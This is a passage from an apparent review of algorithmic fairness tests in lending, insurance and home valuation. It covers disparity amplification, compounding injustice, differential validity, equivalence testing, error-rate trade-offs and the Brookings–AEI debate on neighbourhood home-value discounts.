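Since t and f both lie between 0 and 1, the approval gap cannot exceed the gap in base rates. But this limit depends on which outcome is used as the benchmark. The university's model predicts Y without error, so it satisfies equalised odds, yet the gap in its predictions is still twice the gap in Y′. Two analysts who both want to avoid amplification can therefore choose different tests because they disagree about how far to trust the data.

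Yeom and Tschantz find two other common tests inadequate even when the data are perfect. One is predictive parity, which requires people who receive the same prediction to succeed equally often in each group. Suppose that each group has 1,000 members, of whom 600 succeed in the reference group and 400 in the protected group. A model approves 990 people in the reference group and 10 in the protected group. Six of those 10 would succeed, as would four of the 10 people it refuses in the reference group, so about 60% of approved people and 40% of refused people succeed in each group. The model passes the test, although the gap in approval rates is 98 percentage points and the gap in success rates is 20.

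Calibration is stricter, because a score of 50% must mean a 50% chance. The groups' average scores must therefore differ by exactly as much as their base rates. But a cutoff can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. Suppose that half of each group would repay a loan. A model scores everyone in one group at 50%. In the other group, it correctly identifies 2% of the members as certain to default, scores them at zero and gives everyone else about 51%. The scores are calibrated, yet a lender with a cutoff of 50.5% approves 98% of the second group and nobody from the first.

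These models are contrived, and someone who used all the predictive data would be unlikely to build one. They show that a model can pass either test even though its decisions differ between groups far more than the real outcomes do. They are not evidence that lenders' models often behave this way.

A lender that defenders of the market view consider even-handed can also meet the definition of amplification. In the earlier example of the 10% cutoff, the lender approved 80% of the reference group and 50% of the protected group. Based on their default risks, 94.4% of applicants in the reference group and 86% in the protected group would have repaid. The approval gap is 30 points and the repayment gap is 8.4, so the lender amplifies the disparity even if its risk estimates are perfect. Yeom and Tschantz treat amplification as a reason to ask for an explanation, not as proof of unfairness. This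 lender's explanation is that a default costs it nine times what a repaid loan earns. That explains the policy, but it doesn't show that the people the lender refuses, four-fifths of whom would repay, should bear the burden.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either extreme assumption is true, so they add a middle case. They define α, a number between 0 and 1, as the gap in the construct divided by the gap in the benchmark. A model passes their test if its output gap is no more than α times the benchmark gap. For the university, α is 0.5 and the test allows a gap of 10 points. In the housing example, discrimination accounts for half of the $60,000 difference, so the same reasoning would allow a gap of $30,000.

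A wrong guess about α causes problems in either direction. If the university set α at 0, it would require demographic parity, and no model could then be right about more than 95% of students, averaged over the two groups. If it set α at 1, the model in the table would pass. Yeom and Tschantz leave the choice to social research and public dialogue. That is a serious weakness for an auditor who needs a verdict, although researchers have tried to estimate how much discrimination lowers home prices.

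Yeom and Tschantz also decline to offer a method for removing amplification from a model, because they think that would be "treating the symptom rather than the cause". Making predictions equal would not fix a biased benchmark, which needs better measurement, or a model that lacks useful information, which needs better data.

### Compounding injustice

The legal philosopher Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, focuses more on cases where the benchmark describes people correctly, unlike in the university example. Someone may really be a worse credit risk because employers discriminated against them. Hellman argues that a decision maker who uses such a fact to that person's disadvantage can compound the original injustice, and that this is a moral reason against the decision.

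In Hellman's main example, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse and wants life insurance. Abuse victims are more likely to die during the policy period, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge her more. Although the insurer did not abuse Amy, it uses the abuse as its reason for the higher price, which adds a financial harm to the physical one. Those are the two parts of compounding: the decision maker acts on the injustice or its immediate effects, and doing so deepens or entrenches the harm. A more accurate model would not solve this, because it would identify Amy's extra risk more reliably and the insurer would still charge her for it.

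The decision maker need not know or care about the injustice. Aliyah went to a school that was poor because the state distributed money unjustly, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, since it chooses its hiring criteria against a background of unjust schooling. Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. A lender wary of relying on income might switch to credit history, health and marital status, but low pay and discrimination may have damaged all three. A model's new predictors can therefore reflect the same injustice, unless its builder specifically looks for ones less connected to it.

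Hellman first set out the idea in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), drawing on a 1969 US court decision against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman applies it to state algorithms that use sex as a predictor, arguing that courts should ask why sex predicts the trait in question and presume against using sex if the likely reason is past injustice.

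Hellman treats compounding as one reason among others, which good reasons on the other side can outweigh, and uses this to answer the objection that the principle would ruin lenders and insurers. For example, the lender with the 10% cutoff would lose an average of $100 on an applicant with an 11% default risk and $1,000 on one with a 20% risk. If discrimination explains both applicants' risk, the lender might have sufficient reason to approve the first but still refuse the second. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people near the cutoff.

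In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge more and suggests spreading the cost across all customers. An insurer that did this alone could lose business to cheaper rivals, so spreading the cost may require a law that binds all insurers. Hellman cites a count of 42 US states that ban at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

It is harder to know whether injustice caused a given correlation. Hellman says that a decision maker should act on the best available evidence, and that the reason against compounding weakens as the causal story becomes less certain. That is a good answer to whether a reason exists, but it is less helpful to someone building a model, who needs a number. An insurer can estimate what Amy would have paid without the abuse by looking at similar women who were not victims. A lender has no comparable way to estimate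 what Darnell's credit score would be if employers had treated him fairly, because discrimination could have affected his education, job, health and savings, as well as those of the people around him.

### Inequality that follows race or sex

Eidelson avoids this problem by arguing that inequality that follows a visible trait such as race is bad for a society, however it arose. Employers come to expect less of a disadvantaged group's members, who then have less reason to invest in their skills, which confirms the employers' expectations. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks spread each member's bad luck to others in the group. The case for reducing such inequality would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently, so making that case doesn't require estimating what a world without discrimination would look like.

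Selecting people by accurate predictions tends to preserve the pattern of inequality, and Eidelson expects imperfect predictions to enlarge it. High performers from a disadvantaged group often have less in common with other high performers, which makes them harder to identify. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in the other would do a job well. A model identifies 40 of the 50 but only 18 of the 30, and the employer hires no one else. The ratio between the groups is 0.60 for applicants who would do the job well but 0.45 for those hired, and the gap grows from 20 points to 22. In Yeom and Tschantz's terms, the model has amplified the disparity even though its benchmark is unbiased.

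Eidelson's account is also a reply to the objection that equalizing outcomes treats only the symptom of inequality. If unequal outcomes contribute to the expectations and networks that produce later inequality, they are part of the cause. A lender that approves more people from a disadvantaged group may change what the group's members can pass on to their children and what others expect of them.

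This reply depends on the loans helping borrowers. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach more Black applicants, many of whom then default and face foreclosure or bankruptcy. If they end up worse off than if they had never borrowed, the concern about patterned inequality is a reason to keep the original criteria, even though they produce a larger disparity. Eidelson therefore accepts the market side's main practical warning, but makes it depend on what happens to borrowers rather than on whether the bank's predictions were accurate. Eidelson offers no data on how often relaxed criteria do more harm than good.

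Eidelson considers this a more plausible moral theory than Hellman's. The two theories can favour different people. Suppose a White applicant has bad credit because an abusive partner ran up debts in her name, and a Black applicant has bad credit because of an illness unrelated to any injustice. Hellman's principle gives a lender a reason to help the White applicant, while Eidelson's gives it a reason to help the Black applicant. Hellman is also open to a duty not to compound misfortune, which would cover both applicants.

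In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen objects that group averages hide how benefits and harms are distributed within each group, whereas distributive justice is about individuals. He adds that a group's disadvantage in one area is not unjust if the overall distribution is just, and that strict equality seems open to the levelling-down objection. A bank could close its approval gap by refusing everyone, which would help nobody. Eidelson can reply that a racial pattern matters only because of what it does to individuals, so there is no reason to make a change that leaves everyone worse off. The levelling-down objection is more damaging to demographic parity as a fixed rule, since a bank that refused everyone would satisfy it.

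### Equal treatment of equal merit

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that researchers should look directly at people's welfare. In one of his two scenarios, a company uses an algorithm to promote the employees predicted to contribute most to profits. It promotes Emily and Greg, who are White, but not their Black colleagues Lakisha and Jamal. An audit finds that the algorithm predicted Lakisha was more likely to have children and Jamal was more likely to have to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not discriminatory, because it maximises profits as intended.

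Kasy thinks this testimony follows from the usual definitions of fairness. Most of them allow unequal treatment of people who differ in merit, defined as their contribution to the decision maker's goal. A test built on such a definition checks whether the company has departed from its goal of profit, not whether the promotions leave Black employees further behind.

Kasy supports the point with a proof that, as a company's profits approach what it would earn with perfect foresight, the gaps between groups in error rates shrink towards zero. If every decision is right, every group's error rates are zero. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each deserve promotion on merit. If the company misjudges 1% of all employees, the groups' wrongful refusal rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. If it misjudges 10%, they can differ by 40. The proof therefore guarantees a small gap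 only when predictions are nearly perfect. With ordinary data, a profit-maximising firm can fail the same tests badly, as the lender with wrongful refusal rates of 17% and 47% did. Kasy's broader criticism still holds, because even a company that passed every merit-based test could widen racial inequality.

His alternative is to estimate how each decision rule changes people's welfare and add up the results, usually with more weight on those who are worse off. If Y is a person's welfare, an analyst can compare rules by the average of v(Y), where v rises more slowly as Y increases. Suppose income stands in for welfare and v is the square root. A $10,000 raise then counts about 45% more for someone who earns $40,000 than for someone who earns $90,000. Under this approach, Lakisha's lower expected profit does not by itself justify giving the promotion to someone better off.

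Demographic parity comes closer to this goal than merit-based tests do, but it isn't the same thing. If a promotion is worth one unit of welfare to everyone and Black employees start one unit behind, equal promotion rates leave that gap unchanged. Equal rates also don't determine who within each group gets promoted.

Kasy acknowledges that someone has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much weight to give each person. A company's owners could object that their losses matter too, and he allows for a mixed measure that gives profits some weight. These choices are as contestable as α, but they require evidence about how people with similar characteristics fare with and without the favourable decision, rather than an estimate of a world without discrimination. A lender with a fixed cutoff never lends to anyone above it, so it can't tell from its own records whether the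 30 applicants with a 20% default risk would be better off with a loan.

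## The case for testing errors instead of outcomes

On a third view, groups may receive different predictions, but a model should be equally accurate for each group and should not err against any of them. A lender may approve fewer people from a group that defaults more often, as long as it identifies reliable borrowers in that group as well as it does in others. An insurer may charge a group more if its members' claims cost more, but it should not systematically overestimate those costs.

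These are separate requirements, because a model's errors for one group can average zero and still be larger in magnitude than its errors for other groups.

### Differential validity in lending

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that US lending regulators have looked at the wrong disparity, or at least at only one of two. They define a lending policy's validity as how accurately its decisions track loan success, which usually means repayment. Differential validity is a difference in that accuracy between groups.

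Their example resembles the earlier one of a company that hired carefully from one group and at random from the other. A lender uses a highly accurate score for one group and flips a coin for the other, approving half of each. If half of each group would repay, a creditworthy applicant in the first group is almost certain to get a loan, while one in the second has only an even chance.

To measure this, Caro and colleagues use the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), which is the lender's approval rate among applicants in group a who would repay. It equals one minus the wrongful refusal rate. They acknowledge that an analyst could reasonably look instead at loans to people who default, because foreclosures have widened racial gaps in wealth.

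Unreliable scores harm a group in two ways. Lenders refuse or overcharge members whose scores are too low, while members whose scores are too high take on loans they can't repay. Lenders have some incentive to improve their models, but Caro and colleagues doubt that it is strong enough. A smaller group with sparse data may cost more to model than it brings in, and a lender that refuses a good applicant does not bear the applicant's loss.

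The main evidence that credit scores are less reliable for some groups comes from *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), which combined credit records for 50 million Americans with property records and marketing data on the same people. The paper measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who later defaults as riskier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5. For minority and low-income mortgage applicants, the AUC of a widely used score was 7% to 9% lower than for other applicants.

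Blattner and Nelson then asked whether the fault was in the model or in the data. They trained a separate model for each group and also changed how much weight each group had in training, but neither narrowed the gap much. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans or a shorter history, explained about half of it. A lender could therefore discover the problem with an error test and still need more information about the applicants, rather than a better algorithm, to fix it.

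However, both the true positive rate and the AUC can differ between groups for reasons other than the quality of the model. The earlier lender with a 10% cutoff knew every applicant's true default risk, yet its true positive rates were 83% for the reference group and 53% for the protected group because of infra-marginality. Its AUC would be 0.77 for the reference group and 0.62 for the protected group, because the protected group's safe and risky applicants were closer together in risk and so harder for any score to separate. Blattner and Nelson accept that default may be inherently harder to predict in some groups, and give this as one possible reason for the part of the gap that credit files don't explain.

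They therefore built a model of mortgage lending that estimates the noise in credit scores separately from the spread of real default risk. In this model, the noise for minority applicants has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. If scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would come from loans worth making that lenders now refuse. These figures are simulations that assume bell-shaped distributions and ignore how lenders set interest rates, so they are less certain than the AUC results. But they address the worry about infra-marginality and suggest that inaccuracy is an important cause of unequal approval rates.

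Caro and colleagues find a legal basis for their proposal in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose stated purpose is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". But regulators have focused on approval rates, interest rates and fees. In a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Financial, for example, the evidence was that Black borrowers paid an average dealer markup 0.29 percentage points higher than White borrowers with similar base rates. One exception was a 2020 agreement in which the US consumer finance regulator required the online lender Upstart to test its model's accuracy for each group.

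Caro and colleagues worry that lenders avoid more predictive models because better predictions can widen the approval gap. They also expect a focus on accuracy to appeal to people who dislike adjusting outcomes, at a time when a 2025 executive order has told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects alone. They want regulators to consider disparities in errors alongside disparities in outcomes. This is sensible because a lender could pass a test of equal outcomes alone by approving applicants at random.

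### Three checks on home valuations

Valuation models are easier to test than lending models, because a home's sale price can be observed whatever the model predicted. A task force of the Appraisal Foundation, a US organisation that sets standards for property appraisers, has proposed a way to test them. The task force's chair, Lee Kennedy, runs AVMetrics, which sells tests of these models. In *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, Kennedy (2023) told federal regulators that testers should compare valuations with open-market prices and check for three kinds of error: outlying valuations, statistical bias and statistical variance.

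An outlying valuation misses the price by a wide margin. Statistical bias is a tendency to miss in one direction, and statistical variance is the spread of the errors. Kennedy's letter gives no formulas or thresholds. An invented example shows why a tester needs all three checks. Suppose 100 homes in each of three areas sell for $240,000 apiece, and a miss of more than 15% counts as an outlier.

| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
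|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations | Half 8% too high, half 8% too low | All 4% too low | 96 exact, two 25% too high, two 25% too low |
| Outlying valuations | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Statistical bias (mean error) | 0% | −4% | 0% |
| Statistical variance (shown as the standard deviation of the errors) | 8% | 0% | 5% |

Each area does worst on a different check. In a fairness test, the analyst would compare these results between neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups. For example, Zhu and colleagues found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods, which could show up as greater variance or more outliers.

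Kennedy thinks that outliers do the most tangible harm to consumers in a protected group and variance the least. This is plausible for an individual, since a valuation $60,000 below the price can stop a sale or a refinancing. It is less convincing for a whole neighbourhood, because the two low valuations in Area C are $120,000 too low in total, while those in Area B are $9,600 too low on every home, or $960,000 in total.

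AVMetrics uses recent sales between willing, unrelated buyers and sellers as its benchmark. It sends AVM companies between 750,000 and 1.2 million addresses a quarter without the sale prices, and the companies return their valuations within 48 hours. AVMetrics also has a way to stop models from anchoring on the asking price. Otherwise, a model that mostly copied asking prices could look accurate in every neighbourhood but do badly on homes that aren't for sale, including most homes being refinanced.

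Whether a test finds bias can depend on which errors it counts. According to GlobeSt's *Veros Claims No Evidence of Racial Bias in Its AVM* (2022), the valuation company Veros tested its own model for a correlation between a neighbourhood's racial make-up and the number of homes overvalued or undervalued by more than 15%, and reported no evidence of racial bias. Because this test counts only large errors, it would not have detected the problem in Area B of the example, where the model undervalues every owner's home.

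The industry's new common confidence score is a weak guide to fairness for the same reason. Dohnert (2025), in *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*, reports that AVM companies previously gave lenders ratings as different as "92", "B" and "High" for the same property. The common score instead reflects how often valuations come within 10% of market value, a measure Kennedy had recommended. Area B would get a perfect score and Area C 96%. MISMO (2025), the mortgage industry's standards organisation, called the score a first step and said it was also developing standards for fairness testing.

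Without such standards, lenders have a lot of freedom. Federal rules that took effect in October 2025 require quality controls for AVMs. Some commenters had asked for standards for testing AVMs, but according to the Federal Reserve, the final rule largely followed the proposal. Kennedy had warned that many lenders would do the minimum under such a flexible rule, and estimated that a rigorous programme would take 100 to 400 hours a year, while regulators had allowed for fewer than 20. Kennedy's company would profit from stricter rules, but regular tests need sales data, clean samples and statistical work, which are hard to fit into 20 hours.

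### From a fairness standard to a pass or fail

Even with the right error measure, a tester has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and how certain the result must be. Huang and Hooker (2026) try to answer both questions for insurers in *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing*. They criticise existing guidance for recommending tests, such as comparing average premiums, without specifying which idea of fairness they represent, and for giving no sound way to judge from the measured gap whether prices are fair. A simple difference in premiums doesn't account for chance, while a significance test flags trivial gaps in large data sets and can miss serious ones in small data sets.

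Huang and Hooker turn four ideas of fairness into hypotheses about measurable quantities:

| Criterion | Idea of fairness | What the analyst estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionate impact | A rating variable should not materially change a group's prices | The group's average predicted price with the variable, minus the average without it, in a matched sample |
| Proxy discrimination | A rating variable should not stand in for group membership | How much the variable's coefficient changes when the analyst adds group membership to the regression |
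| Conditional demographic parity | People with the same legitimate risk factors should pay the same, whatever their group | The difference in average price between groups, holding those factors constant |
| Sufficiency | The same predicted cost should mean the same actual cost in every group | The difference in average actual outcome between groups, for people with the same prediction |

Sufficiency is the only one of the four that tests a model's errors. It extends calibration from yes-or-no outcomes to amounts of money. It can conflict with conditional demographic parity. Suppose two groups of drivers have identical risk factors on file, but one group's claims average $600 and the other's $500. An insurer that predicts and charges $550 for everyone satisfies conditional demographic parity but violates sufficiency, because the groups have the same prediction but different average claims.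 An insurer that predicts and charges $600 and $500 does the reverse. An auditor told only to test for fairness could therefore fail either insurer.

To reach a verdict, Huang and Hooker reverse the usual burden of proof. An ordinary significance test presumes that the gap is zero and looks for evidence against that. Their method, equivalence testing, presumes that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance δ, and a model passes only if the data show otherwise:

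presumption: |gap| ≥ δ
to pass: the whole confidence interval must lie between −δ and +δ

If the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance, the model fails. If it crosses the edge, the auditor has too little information to decide and should collect more data or investigate. For a criterion like proxy discrimination, where the aim is to detect a problem, Huang and Hooker flag a variable only if the interval shows that the change in its coefficient is larger than a set minimum.

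The two banks each approve 60% of one group and 45% of the other. A draft Colorado insurance regulation allows a gap of five percentage points in approval rates. By that limit, the bank with 200 applicants per group fails, because the 90% confidence interval for its gap runs from about 7 to 23 points. For the bank with 20 per group, the interval runs from 11 points in the second group's favour to 41 points against it. This bank would pass an ordinary significance test, but under equivalence testing the result is inconclusive until there is more evidence.

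The price of this caution is that a fair company with little data may be unable to prove it. Huang and Hooker give an approximate minimum sample size:

n ≥ 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² ÷ (δ − |Δ|)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of prices after the analyst accounts for risk factors, Δ is the true gap, and the z terms reflect the chosen error rates. Suppose σ is $100 and the tolerance δ is $18.51, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit and an 80% chance of correctly passing a fair one. The minimum sample is about 360 quotes if the true gap is zero and about 1,700 if it is $10, even though a $10 gap is well within the tolerance. Huang and Hooker therefore recommend that a failed test prompt further investigation instead of an automatic penalty.

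They tried the method on car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Illinois in 2017. The data cover 34 insurers and 923 postcodes, 104 of which had a mostly non-White population. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Before any adjustment, the average premium was $482 in mostly non-White postcodes and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%. Average claims costs per insured vehicle differed by only 11.6%.

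For each insurer, Huang and Hooker estimated

log(premium) = α + β × minority postcode + γ × log(claims cost) + κ × Chicago + error

where the second and fourth terms use 1 for yes and 0 for no. The coefficient β is the gap that remains after the analyst holds average claims costs and a Chicago location constant. It corresponded to between $34 and $158 a year, or 9% to 43%. Huang and Hooker required the gap to stay within both 5% of the average premium, which is $18.51, and a ratio of 0.80. All 34 insurers failed.

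Whether a failure is substantial depends on the tolerance, although Huang and Hooker call every failure substantial. A ratio of 0.80 allows one group to pay up to 25% more than the other, whereas the dollar limit allows only 5%. By the ratio alone, 17 of the 34 insurers would have passed, nine would have failed and eight would have been unclear. Every gap was positive, so the upper edge of the ratio band is the one that matters, although Huang and Hooker say that no insurer came near the lower edge. They take both tolerances from regulators and don't say what should justify them. Their method makes the moral judgement explicit and fixes it before anyone sees the data, but it doesn't determine whether the tolerance should be 5% or 25%.

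The results also concern prices rather than errors. Huang and Hooker tested conditional demographic parity but report no results for sufficiency, because testing it would require each insurer's own losses. Their claims data are averages for all drivers and all insurers in a postcode from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are for one careful driver in 2017. An insurer could have good reasons to charge that driver more in some postcodes that don't appear in these data. The study demonstrates the method well and provides strong evidence of a price gap, but it can't show that insurers overestimated anyone's risk.

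### Why a model can't equalise every kind of error

A short calculation shows why calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ. Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. The tool's precision is the share of flagged defendants who do reoffend, its true positive rate is the share of reoffenders it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags by mistake. For a group with base rate b, these quantities are linked:

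false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

Suppose two groups of 800 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.7 in both.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged correctly (70% of reoffenders) | 280 | 112 |
| Flagged in total (precision 0.8) | 350 | 140 |
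| Flagged by mistake | 70 | 28 |
| Do not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

Among people who do not reoffend, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second, even though the tool is equally precise in both groups and flags the same share of reoffenders in each. This gap can arise without anyone treating the groups differently.

The court could equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To bring the first group's rate down to 4.4% without losing precision, the tool would have to find just 17.5% of that group's reoffenders instead of 70%. To raise the second group's rate to 17.5% while still finding 70% of reoffenders, it would have to flag 112 innocent people instead of 28, and its precision would drop to 50%. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone by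 mistake.

This was the issue in a dispute over COMPAS, the risk score used in Broward County. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups. Caro and colleagues cite two proofs from 2017, one by Alexandra Chouldechova and one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, that several such measures can't all be equal across groups except in special cases.

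Comparing error rates between groups therefore doesn't avoid the moral disagreement over outcomes. An analyst still has to decide whether it matters more that a score means the same thing for everyone or that innocent people face the same risk of a mistake.

Equal errors can also conflict with equal outcomes. The earlier proof about amplification showed that if a lender's two error rates are each the same across groups, its approval gap is |t − f| times the gap in base rates. When base rates differ, the approval gap is zero only if t equals f, meaning the lender is as likely to approve a future defaulter as a future repayer. Caro and colleagues call for research on how to balance the two aims but don't propose a rule.

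### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. It can count defaults among its borrowers, but to calculate a true positive rate it also needs to know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. It approves 60 people in the first group, of whom 55 repay, and 40 in the second, of whom 36 repay. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 55 ÷ 95, or 58%, in the first group and 36 ÷ 96, or 37.5%, in the second. The lender's records don't show which refused applicants would have repaid, so the gap could be large in either direction, or there could be no gap.

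Blattner and Nelson deal with this problem in two ways. For their AUC estimates, they looked at whether people whose mortgage applications had failed later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who got mortgages, default on other loans was closely related to default on the mortgage. However, not having mortgage payments could make a car loan easier to repay. The method also can't cover refused applicants with no other loans, who often have the least information in their credit files.

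The lending model uses the timing of government examinations. US regulators periodically check whether banks serve their local communities, and banks approve more mortgages just before a check. The extra borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly refused, so their repayments show how risky applicants near the cutoff are. If these marginal borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, the bank learns a lot from its screening, and if they default at about the same rate, it learns little. This evidence is more direct than the evidence from car loans, but it is about people near the cutoff. Estimates for applicants far above the cutoff rely on the model's assumptions.

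Home valuations have a milder version of the problem. Most homes don't sell in a given year, so tests based on sales can't check whether those homes are valued accurately, even though their owners may need an accurate valuation to refinance.

The error view also inherits any injustice in the benchmark, such as uneven arrests or discrimination by home buyers. A model that values the earlier $240,000 homes at exactly their sale price passes all three of the task force's checks, even though the homes would have sold for $270,000 without discrimination. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Center for Responsible Lending told federal regulators that discrimination has left homes in Black communities consistently undervalued, and that AVMs could repeat the bias in human appraisals on a mass scale.

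## Whether market prices are a sound benchmark: home values

Auditors of valuation models, including those who use the three AVM error checks, usually treat a home's sale price as the right answer. That makes sense if the model is meant to predict market prices. Whether matching sale prices also shows that the model is fair depends partly on whether buyers discriminate. Much of the research on that question concerns one estimate that homes in Black neighbourhoods in the United States are worth about 23% less than similar homes elsewhere.

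### The Brookings estimate

In 2018 Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared home values between census tracts (areas of roughly 4,000 people). According to Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*, the median home value in majority-Black tracts was 55% lower than in White ones. Part of the gap arose because homes in majority-Black tracts were older, smaller and less often detached, and because school test scores there were lower, although shops and public transport were closer. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found a gap of 23% between majority-Black tracts and tracts with very few or no Black residents. That comes to $48,000 per home, or $156 billion across all majority-Black neighbourhoods.

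They used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic adds to home values and what gap remains between tracts that match on all of them. *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions* (Peter, 2022), testimony to Congress from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, lists the 23 characteristics. Eight mainly describe the housing, such as the number of rooms, the year of construction and the share of detached homes. The other 15 describe the neighbourhood, including commuting times, walkability, school test scores, libraries, restaurants and the share of households headed by single mothers. The list has no measure of crime, lot size or state of repair.

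The 23% is therefore a remainder and doesn't directly measure discrimination. Brookings says it doesn't know "with any precision" what explains it, but considers racial discrimination the best available explanation. Even if discrimination explains the entire 23%, most of the original gap has other immediate causes. If a home in a White tract is worth $100,000 and one in a majority-Black tract is worth $45,000, removing a 23% discount would raise the second to about $58,000. Discrimination would then account for roughly $13,000 of the $55,000 difference.

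### The AEI critique and the reply

Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the AEI Housing Center reran the analysis with Brookings's data and code and got nearly the same result. When they added one control, each neighbourhood's average credit score, the gap across 32,998 tracts went from −21.8% to 0.3%, so no discount remained. Peter concludes that Brookings confused race with socioeconomic status, meaning income, wealth, credit and family circumstances.

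The arithmetic behind this objection is simple. If an analyst leaves out credit, then

measured discount = discount due to race + (effect of credit on prices × difference in credit)

Suppose that home prices are 3% higher for each 10-point rise in a neighbourhood's average credit score, and that majority-Black neighbourhoods score 70 points lower. The difference in credit scores would then produce a 21% discount in those neighbourhoods even if no buyer cared about race.

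Brookings objects that the credit score is a proprietary index, and that outsiders can't tell whether it includes a neighbourhood's racial make-up. Peter answers that the index averages ordinary credit scores, which don't use race, and cites a 2007 Federal Reserve report showing that the credit histories behind such scores aren't proxies for race. That answers the narrow objection well, but AEI's own estimates have varied. In the version of the critique that Brookings answered, adding the credit score left a discount of 13%.

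AEI also used the share of mortgages that went to a single borrower instead of a couple or other joint applicants. Brookings points out that this variable is itself closely related to race, because 70% of approved Black applicants had no co-applicant, compared with 50% of approved White applicants. Brookings didn't have the credit scores, so it tried other measures of residents' means:

| What the analysts held constant | Estimated discount in majority-Black tracts |
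|---|---|
| The original 23 characteristics | 23% |
| The same, plus median income and education | 22% |
| The same 23, plus the size of mortgages relative to income or home value, and the single-borrower share | 15% to 16% |
| The same 23, plus the neighbourhood credit score (AEI) | None |

In another test, AEI compared only tracts with similar incomes and found a discount of 16%, or 9% with fewer controls. Brookings replied that this result depended on excluding rich and poor neighbourhoods, and that with all neighbourhoods included, the discount was at least 14% in every income band.

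Both sides also looked for places where they could separate the effects of race and socioeconomic status. Among tracts where less than 1% of residents were Black, AEI found home value gaps of up to 51% between higher- and lower-status tracts. Peter argues that racial bias can't explain those gaps. They are good evidence that status affects prices, but they don't show that race has no effect of its own.

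Brookings compared Black with Latino neighbourhoods, since the two groups have broadly similar incomes and education. Before controlling for income and education, it found a discount of 28% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 15% in Latino ones. With those controls, the discounts were 23% and 3%. This comparison is Brookings's best reply, because a purely economic explanation should account for both discounts about equally well. It would be stronger if it had included credit scores, which may differ between Black and Latino neighbourhoods even when incomes don't.

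AEI asks why so few higher-income Black buyers choose homes in majority-Black areas if those homes are 23% cheaper for the same quality. One possible answer is that the discount isn't a bargain for a buyer who expects to sell at the same discount later. Another is that these neighbourhoods lack something that buyers value but the 23 controls don't measure.

### What each analysis leaves open

The Brookings study controls for many features of homes and neighbourhoods, but not for the condition of the homes or all of residents' financial resources. The 23% gap could therefore partly reflect differences unrelated to buyers' attitudes to race.

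AEI holds credit constant but doesn't explain why credit differs. Low home values can damage credit, because an owner with little equity has less to borrow against after losing a job. In that case, controlling for credit would remove part of the effect of discrimination along with the effect of socioeconomic status. Peter accepts that lower status among Black Americans "certainly reflects a legacy of past racism and lingering racial bias". Someone who agrees with Hellman that lenders shouldn't compound past injustice could accept AEI's regression and still object to the prices.

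The Brookings controls may hide discrimination too. Howell (2023), a sociologist, argues that governments and industry leaders shaped where good schools, parks, shops and infrastructure are found by investing heavily in White communities. On this view, part of the drop from 55% to 23% is also a result of discrimination, which affected house prices indirectly through school budgets and road building.

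The evidence is strong that a sizeable discount remains after controlling for housing and amenities, but much weaker that bias among today's buyers causes all of it. Analysts who use Yeom and Tschantz's test for disparity amplification therefore can't be sure what value to give α, the share of the price gap a model may reproduce.

### How appraisals affect sale prices

Sale prices also depend partly on professional valuations. Before granting a mortgage, a lender usually has an appraiser check that the home is worth the agreed price. Economists at Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from banks, studied more than 12 million appraisals from 2015 to 2020. According to Brookings, they found that the appraisal was below the agreed price for 7.4% of homes in White neighbourhoods, 12.5% in Black ones and 15.5% in Latino ones.

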